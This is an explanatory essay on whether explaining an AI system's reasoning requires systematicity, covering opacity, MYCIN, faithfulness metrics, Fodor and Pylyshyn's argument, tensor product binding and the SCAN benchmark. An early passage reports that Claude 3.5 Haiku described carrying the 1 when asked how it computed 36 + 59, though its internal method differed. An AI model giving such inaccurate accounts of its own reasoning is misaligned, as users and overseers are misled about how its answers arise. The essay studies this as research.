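# Explainability and Systematicity: Whether Explaining an AI System's Reasoning Requires It to Be Systematic

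## What it means to explain an AI system and to call it systematic

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It deals mostly with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, image classifiers and many tools for medical or financial prediction. Systematicity is an older term from philosophy and cognitive science for several kinds of order in thinking, some within a single thought and others in how many thoughts fit together.

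Explainability and systematicity are connected because a reason for one decision usually has implications for other cases. If a bank clerk turns down a loan because the applicant earns too little, the next applicant with the same income should also be turned down, and a richer one should at least meet the income requirement. An AI system that doesn't treat cases this consistently could still state a reason for its decision, but it is much less clear whether that statement would explain anything.

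### One sum, two machines

A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. It can be programmed to add 36 and 59 the way schoolchildren do. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Every step is written in the program's code, so someone who reads the code can see why the result is 95. They can also work out what the program will do with 37 + 59 or any other sum, because the same few rules apply to all of them.

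Developers train a language model instead of writing such rules into it. An automatic procedure adjusts a vast number of connection strengths, or "weights", until the outputs improve. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, the philosopher Queloz (2025) describes the difference in terms of categories. A symbolic program classifies something as either a "cat" or not, whereas a network represents it as cat-like to a degree, through graded patterns of activity spread over many units.

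Anthropic researchers looked inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it computed 36 + 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used parallel paths. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. This method works, but it differs from the one taught in school, and no one could have learned of it by reading a list of weights. Anthropic acknowledges that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable" to its developers.

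Networks are not necessarily less orderly than symbolic programs. Mathematicians have shown, as Queloz points out, that a network can in principle implement a symbol processor, and a programmer can write a symbolic program full of ad hoc exceptions. The difference is that a reader can see the rules in a symbolic program's code, whereas it takes research to find out whether a network has any.

### Two kinds of opacity

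Queloz distinguishes two things people may mean when they complain that AI is a "black box". *Mechanistic opacity* is not knowing how the network computes its output. *Rational opacity* is not knowing what an answer follows from and why one should accept it.

A symbolic program can have none of the mechanistic kind and still have a great deal of the rational kind. MYCIN, a medical program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, gave advice on bacterial infections by applying several hundred rules. When it asked the doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. The computer scientist William Clancey later tried to turn MYCIN's rules into teaching material for medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a rule that forbids tetracycline for patients under eight.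 Doctors follow this rule because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program didn't include that reason, so a student who asked why could get only the rule.

The order of MYCIN's questions is an even purer case. The program tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so the true answer to "why ask about alcoholism before steroids?" could be that one rule had a lower number than the other. That is a complete account of the mechanism and no reason at all. (Machines are not alone in this. Clancey found that physicians, too, very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.)

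Conversely, anyone can check on paper that 36 + 59 is 95 and accept that answer from a language model without knowing how the network produced it.

So either kind of ignorance can occur without the other, and they matter to different people. Developers who want to repair a model mainly need to understand its mechanism, especially when the output is plainly wrong. Users want to know whether to believe the output, what it fits with, and what counts against it. Queloz is writing about users, and his argument for systematicity concerns rational opacity. A discovery about how a network works internally might therefore help developers a good deal without affecting his argument.

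### Where an explanation can come from

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is a self-explanation, in which the model says why it gave an answer. It may write its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) or justify the answer afterwards. Either way, the result is easy to read, but it is another output of the network, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

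A second approach approximates the model's behaviour from outside, without relying on what the model writes about itself. The analyst takes one input, say a patient's record, looks at how the network answers on slightly different records, and fits a simple model that gives nearly the same answers on similar records. People can read this simpler model, which might be a handful of weighted factors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME and SHAP as working this way. Analysts can also use a small decision tree or a list of rules as the stand-in, and score it by how often its decisions agree with the network's. Such agreement is useful, but two systems can agree on every case anyone has tried and still reach their answers in different ways.

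Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for internal features and computations that cause a model's behaviour, and alter them to test whether they do. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". Researchers found internal activity representing Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, stronger than any explanation it could have written of its own reasoning. In March 2025, however, the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed some hours to understand the computation it found for a prompt of a few dozen words.

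These approaches can disagree, and so can two methods of the same kind. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision by the same model. They also point to an ambiguity in interpreting explanations. If a heatmap shows an image classifier relying on an irrelevant patch of background, a person looking at it cannot tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the classifier is bad.

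### Faithfulness and simulatability

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. The standard discussion, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), contrasts it with *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. Giving that judge a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than giving no explanation.

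Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human graders measure plausibility instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because no one can observe the model's decision-making directly. Explanations also cannot be perfectly faithful, because they are approximations and will leave out something that matters on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

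*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works.

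The same paper shows why an explanation can be faithful without being simulatable. A printout of all the network's weights is perfectly faithful, since the weights are the network, but a person couldn't use it to predict what the network will do next.

Some researchers tie the two notions closely together. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, the case where a human does the predicting, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows them, with AI judges admitted beside the humans. Mayne and colleagues make prediction the test of faithfulness itself. Suppose a model assesses two patients who differ only in age, and finds heart disease in one and not in the other. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation ought to mention it, and a reader of that explanation ought to do better at predicting the model's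 verdict on similar patients. They measure how much better with a ratio:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without the explanation and 79 with it, the explanation has eliminated 9 of the 30 errors, for a score of 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

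The predictor in such tests is often another language model, since human subjects are expensive. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictor models a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, without explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour. On several datasets the predictors still scored above 0.7, apparently because they were solving the task themselves. The subtraction in the formula removes the credit for such guesses, but if the predictor still does not use the explanation when given one, a good explanation will look worthless.

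Testing faithfulness by prediction is practical, but it builds some regularity into the meaning of "faithful". A system might decide each patient's case by a different factor, such as age for one and blood pressure for the next, with no pattern to the choice. A true report of the factor it used for one patient would not help anyone predict its verdict on another, so the report would score about zero on this test. Defining faithfulness through prediction therefore partly assumes that only systematic systems have faithful explanations. It seems better to use "faithfulness" for whether an explanation is true of the case it explains and "simulatability" for whether it helps predict other cases, and then ask how often explanations meet both standards.

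### What "systematic" can mean

The phrase "the systematicity of thought" is ambiguous, partly because "thought" can mean either the act of thinking or what is thought. Queloz distinguishes four senses of the phrase.

| Sense | Where the order lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry in thinking (systematicity in Fodor's sense) | In what thinkers are able to think | Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John" |
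| Microsystematicity | Within a single thought | "John is happy" and "Harry is happy" have a part in common, which can recur in further thoughts |
| Macrosystematicity | Across a whole body of thoughts | Euclid's geometry, which derives many theorems from a few axioms |
| Regulative ideal | In what thinking aims at | Someone who sees a stick look straight in air and bent in water treats the clash as a thing to sort out |

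The symmetry in the top row is an observation about actual minds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor allowed that one could conceive of a mind that can think that Mary loves John but cannot think that John loves Mary, but he held that no such minds exist. The symmetry also concerns abilities rather than beliefs. Most people who think that humans walk dogs do not think that dogs walk humans, though they could entertain the idea. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks give no good explanation of this symmetry. Queloz thinks this challenge has lost much of its force, while Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, consider it unmet.

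Microsystematicity is all or nothing, because a thought either has parts that can recur elsewhere or does not. Macrosystematicity comes in degrees, since a body of thoughts can be more or less consistent, coherent, comprehensive, principled and parsimonious. The regulative ideal, a term from Kant, is a standard that guides thinkers who never fully meet it. In Queloz's usage, a model "strives" for systematicity if it reliably tends to produce outputs that fit together and to correct those that do not, so the term does not require the model to have wishes or aspirations.

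A system can be systematic in one of these senses and not in another. A language model might handle "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary" and still contradict what it said in the previous conversation. Whether explaining an AI system's reasoning requires it to be systematic therefore depends equally on the sense of "systematic" and the purpose of the explanation. It helps to ask three questions separately.

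1. Can anyone explain an unsystematic system at all? If tracing the causes of one output is enough, as with the sum 36 + 59, then the system's conduct in other cases may not matter.
2. Can people trust its explanations beyond the case at hand? Someone who has read "all birds can fly" will rely on it when the question turns to penguins.
3. Can its explanations give people what they want from reasons? The parents of a seven-year-old could learn MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which is faithful to the program and predicts its advice for every other child of that age, and still not know why they should accept it.

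## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks, and the replies

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* used the symmetry in what people can think to argue that connectionism, which models thinking with neural networks, could not be a theory of the mind. The paper defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols according to rules, and that these symbols have a syntax and a meaning, much like the words of a sentence. This view is called the language of thought hypothesis.

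Both camps accepted that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have parts. On the classical view, the mental representation of "John loves the girl" contains separate parts for John, loving and the girl, and mental processes work on those parts. In the networks of the 1980s, a single unit or a pattern across many units could represent the whole thought without any part of it representing John.

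### The argument

1. Capacities for thinking come in bundles. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbolic system yields these bundles by default, because the two thoughts use the same parts and the same rules of combination.
3. A network can have either wiring. Someone can build it to represent both thoughts or only one of them.
4. A theory of the mind has to explain why all minds have the bundles. Merely allowing for them is not enough.
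5. So connectionism either fails to explain the pattern or explains it by building in structured symbols. In the latter case it only describes how a symbol system runs on network hardware.

The first premise replaced a more ambitious one. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky had argued that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and so must build them from a finite stock of parts. Connectionists could reject that idealisation, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. The new premise requires only a few short sentences as evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps in their grammar, though they do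 in their vocabulary (many people know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer").

Inference shows the same pattern. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four people can also infer it from a version with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. They bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

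The second premise rests on how a grammar works. Suppose a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. Understanding them all also requires compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Idioms aren't compositional, so knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

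The third premise is aimed at networks. A diagram of a network might label one node "P and Q" and another "P and Q and R", but the labels only help the reader, and the nodes themselves have no parts. A builder can connect the second node to P and not the first, so that the network infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". One could even build a mind that draws such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that the architecture is "utterly indifferent" between these possibilities.

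A connectionist could reply that all brains happen to have the orderly wiring. The fourth premise rules out this reply unless the connectionist can name a mechanism that gives every brain this wiring. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one such mechanism, symbolic structure.

### Four sentences on a list

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not rule out a network that behaves systematically, since a network can implement a symbol system. Goodale and Mascarenhas use a language of four sentences to show why correct behaviour is still not an explanation. A symbolic theory would represent the sentences as *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, where *a* is John, *b* is Mary and *R* is "loves". A mind could store these as a list of four unanalysed items and still handle every sentence perfectly.

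Now suppose that every mind anyone examines has all four sentences. The list doesn't explain this, because removing *bRa* would still leave a valid list of three. A grammar with two names and one relation does explain it, because it generates all four and would need an extra clause to block one. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that the brain might store the language as a list, which is probably the most efficient way to store something so small. But they argue that some level of description has to mention the parts, or the completeness of the list looks like a coincidence.

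Adding a third name, *c*, lets the grammar produce nine sentences at once, while the list still has four until someone adds the rest. Success on new sentences is therefore evidence that a system isn't using a bare list, although it doesn't reveal what the system is using instead. If a system gives an explanation that mentions John, Mary and loving, a person who knows the system has a grammar can trust the explanation to carry over to other names much more than a person who knows only that it got four sentences right.

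In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin made the demand stricter. They argued that an account of the mind must show that the bundles of related abilities follow as a matter of law, which philosophers call "nomic necessity". An account that only permits the bundles is not enough, even if every network built so far happens to have them. They were arguing in particular against the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who had proposed a way for networks to combine parts without becoming symbol systems.

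### Binding roles to fillers

An earlier connectionist idea was to have one feature for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these features are no more related to each other than either is to the feature "has a handle", so a system could easily have one without the other. Smolensky's method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* avoids this problem because John has the same representation in every role.

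The method works with vectors, which are lists of numbers and here stand for the activity levels of groups of units. Some vectors represent fillers, such as John and Mary, and others represent the roles that the fillers can play. To keep the example small, hold the relation of loving fixed and use two numbers per vector:

$$\text{John} = (1, 2) \qquad \text{Mary} = (3, 1)$$

$$\text{lover} = (0.6, 0.8) \qquad \text{beloved} = (0.8, -0.6)$$

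To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗, and it gives a small grid of numbers. "John loves Mary" is the sum of two such grids:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{John} \,\otimes\, \text{lover}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Mary} \,\otimes\, \text{beloved}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

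To find out who does the loving, take each row of the result, multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the lover vector, and add:

$$(3 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8,\;\; 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8) = (1, 2) = \text{John}$$

The same procedure with the beloved vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The procedure works because the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The dot product of the lover vector with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so John's vector is unchanged, and its dot product with the beloved vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so Mary's vector contributes nothing.

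Representing "Mary loves John" takes the same four vectors and operations, with the fillers swapped. This gives a different grid, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), and recovering the filler of the lover role now gives Mary. A network that has these vectors and can bind, add and recover can therefore represent both thoughts. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes a fuller version in which loving is also a filler, with its own verb role, and a whole phrase such as "loves Jill" can fill a role in a larger structure.

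Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts are not actually in the grid. Whenever someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, but the grid with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1) doesn't contain John's vector (1, 2) anywhere. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. By this standard the grid represents a structure without having one, and they argued that absent parts cannot cause anything.

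The claim about causes looks weak. Replacing John's vector with Harry's changes the grid, and so changes the answer when the network retrieves the lover. The process is sensitive to which filler was used, even though the filler has no identifiable place in the grid. Aydede finds little argument for the contrary view beyond a rhetorical "how else?", but he considers it an open empirical question whether networks can do everything that structured thinking requires in this way.

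A second complaint was that a vector can be decomposed in more than one way. The grid above is also the sum of (3, 2) bound to the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1) bound to the role (0, 1), so it is unclear what makes it a thought about John and Mary. Guarini replies that classical systems have the same problem. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" forces a machine to divide it into three words instead of "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The machine divides it correctly because of how it is built, and a tensor product network recovers the right fillers for the same reason.

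The objection that matters most for the 1988 argument is Fodor and McLaughlin's point about wiring. They conceded that Smolensky could build a network that represents *aRb* if and only if it represents *bRa*, but objected that he could equally build one that represents *aRb* if and only if it represents some unrelated *zSq*, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" here means nearly anything that runs in parallel and isn't classical, and that such a loose category guarantees nothing. Smolensky's own architecture is more specific. Given the fillers, the roles and the two operations, it guarantees that a network able to represent *aRb* can also represent *bRa*.

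Whether this escapes the dilemma depends on what counts as a symbol system. Guarini thinks it does escape, because the network's steps don't match one for one the steps of a classical system that moves words around. Aydede thinks that any system whose representations have a syntax, and whose processes respond to that syntax, has a language of thought, however it stores the parts. On his view, Smolensky would have found a new and possibly exciting kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but the worked example shows that a network can combine parts in a way that makes the bundles no accident, without containing the parts as separate pieces.

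The argument continued. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several other network models offered as answers and reports that no major classicist had yet conceded in print. In 1997 Fodor published *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, subtitled *Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work*.

### Do symbols guarantee the pattern?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) recount his example in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A symbolic machine has the vocabulary John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the three reversed sentences. The machine builds complex symbols out of simple ones, and their meanings depend on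 the parts and how they combine, yet it can represent John loving Mary and can't represent Mary loving John. So having symbols with parts doesn't entail that these abilities come together.

A classicist can repair the theory by adding that the program must allow every permutation. Aizawa compares such repairs to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, and nothing in that basic scheme explains why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, so he had to add that the circles carrying them stay in line with the Sun. Copernicus needed no such addition, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Aizawa aimed the comparison at connectionists who add a special property to their networks to get the bundles, but a classicist who adds a rule about permutations seems to be in the same position as Ptolemy.

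Recursion does not help either. A recursive grammar applies its rules to their own results, so a system that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, the negation of that, and so on. That guarantees some bundles, but not the one about John and Mary. For any finite set of sentences, someone can write a recursive grammar that produces some and leaves others out.

Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that symbolic systems can have gaps, but defend the weaker claim that such systems are systematic *by default*. Suppose a rule allows any three names to fill the places of a three-term relation. To create a gap, one would have to divide the names into groups and restrict the first place to one group. This makes the rule strictly more complicated, and the added complexity needs some justification. A list of holistic items, by contrast, can have gaps without being any more complicated.

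Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was arguably about defaults rather than laws. They wrote in 1988 that a theory with structured representations would have to "go out of its way" to explain a mind with gaps. This is a sensible way to choose between theories, but it no longer separates symbolic systems from all networks, since a tensor product network would have to go out of its way too. On the question of law, *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* argues that in one sense neither kind of architecture makes systematicity necessary, and that in the sense in which classical architectures do, at least some networks do too. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that special classes of network can be systematic, given considerable mathematical ingenuity and strong design constraints. The 1988 objection still applies to ordinary networks, which are not systematic by default.

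According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, dissatisfaction with defaults led the classicists Phillips and Wilson to category theory in 2014. This branch of mathematics describes things through the maps between them, and they hoped to use it to pick out exactly those symbolic theories that *must* be systematic. The definition of a product, for example, rules out missing combinations. Take the set {John, Mary} twice, once as lovers and once as beloveds. Their product is a set *P* with one map that gives the lover and another that gives the beloved. For any set *Z* with a map to the lovers and a map to the beloveds, exactly one map from *Z* to *P* must agree with both. Suppose *Z* has a single member, which goes to Mary among the lovers and to John among the beloveds. Then *P* must contain the pair (Mary, John). The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs, so a set that lacks any of the four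 is not a product.

The necessity here is real, but it comes from the definition. This leaves open why minds should contain products rather than three-membered sets that fall just short of being products, so Aizawa's worry still applies. A full answer would have to address how minds come to be built as they are.

Likewise, a network architecture that permits gaps in systematicity doesn't thereby predict them. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that because the architecture allows both systematic and unsystematic networks, gaps should turn up everywhere. That would be reasonable if someone chose the wiring at random, but brains develop and learn, and engineers train their networks on text in which the same names turn up in every position. Eponon and colleagues make a similar leap when they trace the failures of present AI models to an architecture that permits unsystematic behaviour. We need experiments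 to find out whether training closes the gaps.

### Structured thought without inner symbols

Even if the bundles need explaining, it doesn't follow that there are symbols in the head. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge in a footnote that both camps can agree that the thought "P and Q" has P as a part and still disagree about whether the mental representation of that thought has any parts. Their argument therefore depends on inner symbols being the best explanation of the pattern, and there may be competing explanations.

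Queloz finds a rival in the philosopher Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, proposed in 1982. If we credit someone with the thought that John is happy, we must suppose that they could also think that John is tired, or tall, or has any other property they can conceive of. They could also think that Harry is happy. Every thought therefore belongs to two series, one about the same person with different properties and one about different people with the same property.

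Evans explicitly declined to conclude that thinkers manipulate symbols, although this sounds like Fodor's view. He explained the structure through abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy uses an ability to think about John and an ability to think about happiness, and they use the same ability to think about happiness when they think that Harry is happy. Queloz adds that the order of explanation may be the reverse of Fodor's. People acquire conceptual abilities through learning and culture, the abilities interact as people use them, and the orderly structure of thought might result from that history. Public language may even supply a structure that thinking would otherwise lack.

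Evans and Fodor also differ about what a gap in systematicity would mean. Fodor claims only that actual minds have no such gaps. Under Evans's constraint, a mind that could not think that John loves Mary could not think that Mary loves John either. By the same constraint, if an AI system could do nothing with "John loves Mary", it would be a mistake to explain its output by saying that it had concluded that Mary loves John. The explanation would need a more modest description of what the system did.

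The constraint sets the standard for crediting a creature with a thought, but it doesn't explain how any creature comes to meet that standard, so a mechanism is still needed. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists in 1988 to explain why these abilities recombine freely, and calling them abilities doesn't explain that. Queloz's suggestion about learning and culture is at least the right kind of answer, though animals are a difficult case for it. If culture and language supply much of the structure, we would expect animals to have many of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn bet they don't have.

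### Recursion without atoms of meaning

Fodor also drew a conclusion about meaning from the bundles. He held that basic concepts are atoms, each of which gets its content from its relation to things in the world, independently of every other concept. The meaning of a complex thought, on his view, depends only on its atoms and their arrangement. Networks fit this view badly because the meaning of a pattern of activity in a network depends on its connections to many other patterns. Connectionists therefore tend towards *holism*, the view that the content of a concept depends on its relations to other concepts.

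The argument for stable meanings has some force. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that if "slower than" meant something slightly different in each premise, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. Calling the meanings "similar" does not help unless we also specify what kind of similarity would keep the inference valid.

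Queloz answers with a distinction from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Thoughts can be *recursive*, meaning that simpler ones can be combined into more complex ones without limit, even if the meaning of a complex thought cannot be read from its own parts alone. Negation is an example. Suppose the meaning of a claim lies in what it excludes. "The patch is not red" is then incompatible with "the patch is scarlet", because being scarlet entails being red. Knowing this requires knowing about scarlet as well as red, but "scarlet" is not part of the sentence. The meanings of all the simpler claims together determine the meaning of the negation, but the meaning of "red" alone does not, so the meaning is holistic even though the construction is fully recursive.

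Queloz also thinks that atoms alone would not be enough for concepts. Someone with a device that lights up whenever it meets an F could sort everything into Fs and non-Fs, but without any idea of what follows from being an F, they would have only a label. If that is right, a network's dependence on relations between patterns doesn't rule out its having concepts.

So connectionists don't have to supply atoms of meaning to account for the bundles. They still have to explain how "slower than" stays constant enough from one premise to the next for the inference to hold, and how a network carries out the recursion. Smolensky's binding is one possible explanation of the recursion, since a bound structure can become a filler in a larger one.

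## Tests of whether networks recombine familiar parts correctly

To find out whether training removes the gaps that a network's architecture allows, researchers train the network on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on combinations they held back.

### What to hold back

A recombination test usually uses a small artificial language, so that the experimenter knows every sentence and the right answer to each. The network trains on some of the sentences and is tested on the rest. Every word in the test also occurs in training, so only the combinations are new. A network should pass if it has learned what each word contributes to a sentence, but it will fail if it has only stored its training sentences.

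How much a network demonstrates by passing one of these tests depends on how new the combinations are to it. Robert Hadley proposed three levels of systematicity in 1994, and *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort the tests that researchers have built since.

| Level | What the network has to handle | Training includes | Test sentence |
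|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations, with every word in a position it has held before | "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
| Quasi | The same, inside a sentence with an embedded clause | "Mary knows that John loves Jim", "Jim loves John" | "Mary knows that Jim loves John" |
| Strong | Words in positions they never held in training, with or without embedded clauses | "Jane loves John", "John loves Mary" | "John loves Jane" |

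People manage the strong level easily. Someone who has heard only about Jane's feelings for other people will still immediately understand the sentence "John loves Jane." A network could reach the weak level with a much cruder method, such as learning which words can come first and which can come last.

To test for strong systematicity, the experimenter has to know which positions each word appeared in during training. Nobody outside the companies knows this for large commercial language models, so Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

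### Teaching a network to jump

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping, and then walking three times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that processes a command one word at a time and was then standard in machine translation.

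With randomly chosen test commands, the best network got 99.8% right. Accuracy was still about 93% with only 4% of the commands in training. But under a random split, the parts of nearly every test command also appear in the training set, so Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity.

In a second version, training included "jump" only by itself but included every command that used "walk", "run" or "look", and the test used commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. Lake and Baroni then did the same with "turn left", and the best network got 90.3% right. They attribute the difference to training, in which the networks had produced a left turn for "walk left" and many other commands, but a jump only for the single word "jump".

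With 8 longer "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Someone who understood the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb. Even the successful networks had strange gaps. One that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

A third version trained the networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take more. The best score was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the experimenters gave the network the correct output length, so part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right point.

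Lake and Baroni found similar gaps in a small English–French translation task. They added an invented adjective to the training data by including the sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy", but all eight with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

These networks are obsolete, and later ones do far better on the "jump" test. But the experiments still show how much a score can depend on which examples the experimenter leaves out of training. With the same commands and the same family of networks, someone could have reported near-perfect success or near-total failure.

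### Behaviour and representation

*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to Vegner and colleagues, the paper found that a few simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN without structured representations.

Vegner and colleagues therefore separate *behavioural* systematicity (systematic performance on tasks) from *representational* systematicity (systematic structure in the internal states that produce it). Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most of the tests that cite it measure behaviour. Tests differ in what their results reveal about representations, and Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases.

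1. The test can be solved by a shortcut, or has some other flaw. Then neither a high nor a low score is evidence about representations. Psychologists had this problem with a task in which an animal sees two red shapes and has to choose two blue shapes over a red one and a blue one. The task was meant to show a grasp of sameness, but some animals solved it by responding to how much variety each set contained.
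2. The test really does require recombination, and the network passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations must be systematic. If someone looked inside and found that they were not, that would overturn the 1988 argument.
3. The test really does require recombination, and the network fails. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them, much as a distracted child may fail to look for a hidden toy that it knows is still there.

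It is hard to be sure that a test has no flaw. COGS, another widely used benchmark, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Other researchers later rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, for instance by removing irrelevant symbols. The same networks then did much better on new sentence structures, so the notation had evidently caused some of their earlier failures.

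The kind of systematicity that matters depends on what an explanation claims. If it only describes how the system will treat similar cases, systematic behaviour is enough to make it reliable. But if the explanation is that the system reached its answer by combining an idea of John with an idea of loving, it is also a claim about representations, which requires evidence from inside the network.

### Practising on 100,000 small languages

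Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, report a way to train networks to recombine familiar parts, which they call *meta-learning for compositionality*. A network trains on a long series of tiny languages, and the words change their meanings from each language to the next. Skill at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them carries over between languages, while memorised meanings do not.

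One of these languages has four words for colours. "Dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. It also has three words that do something to the colours around them:

- "wif" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax wif" is yellow yellow yellow;
- "zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "blicket zup fep" is pink red pink;
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "blicket kiki fep" is red pink.

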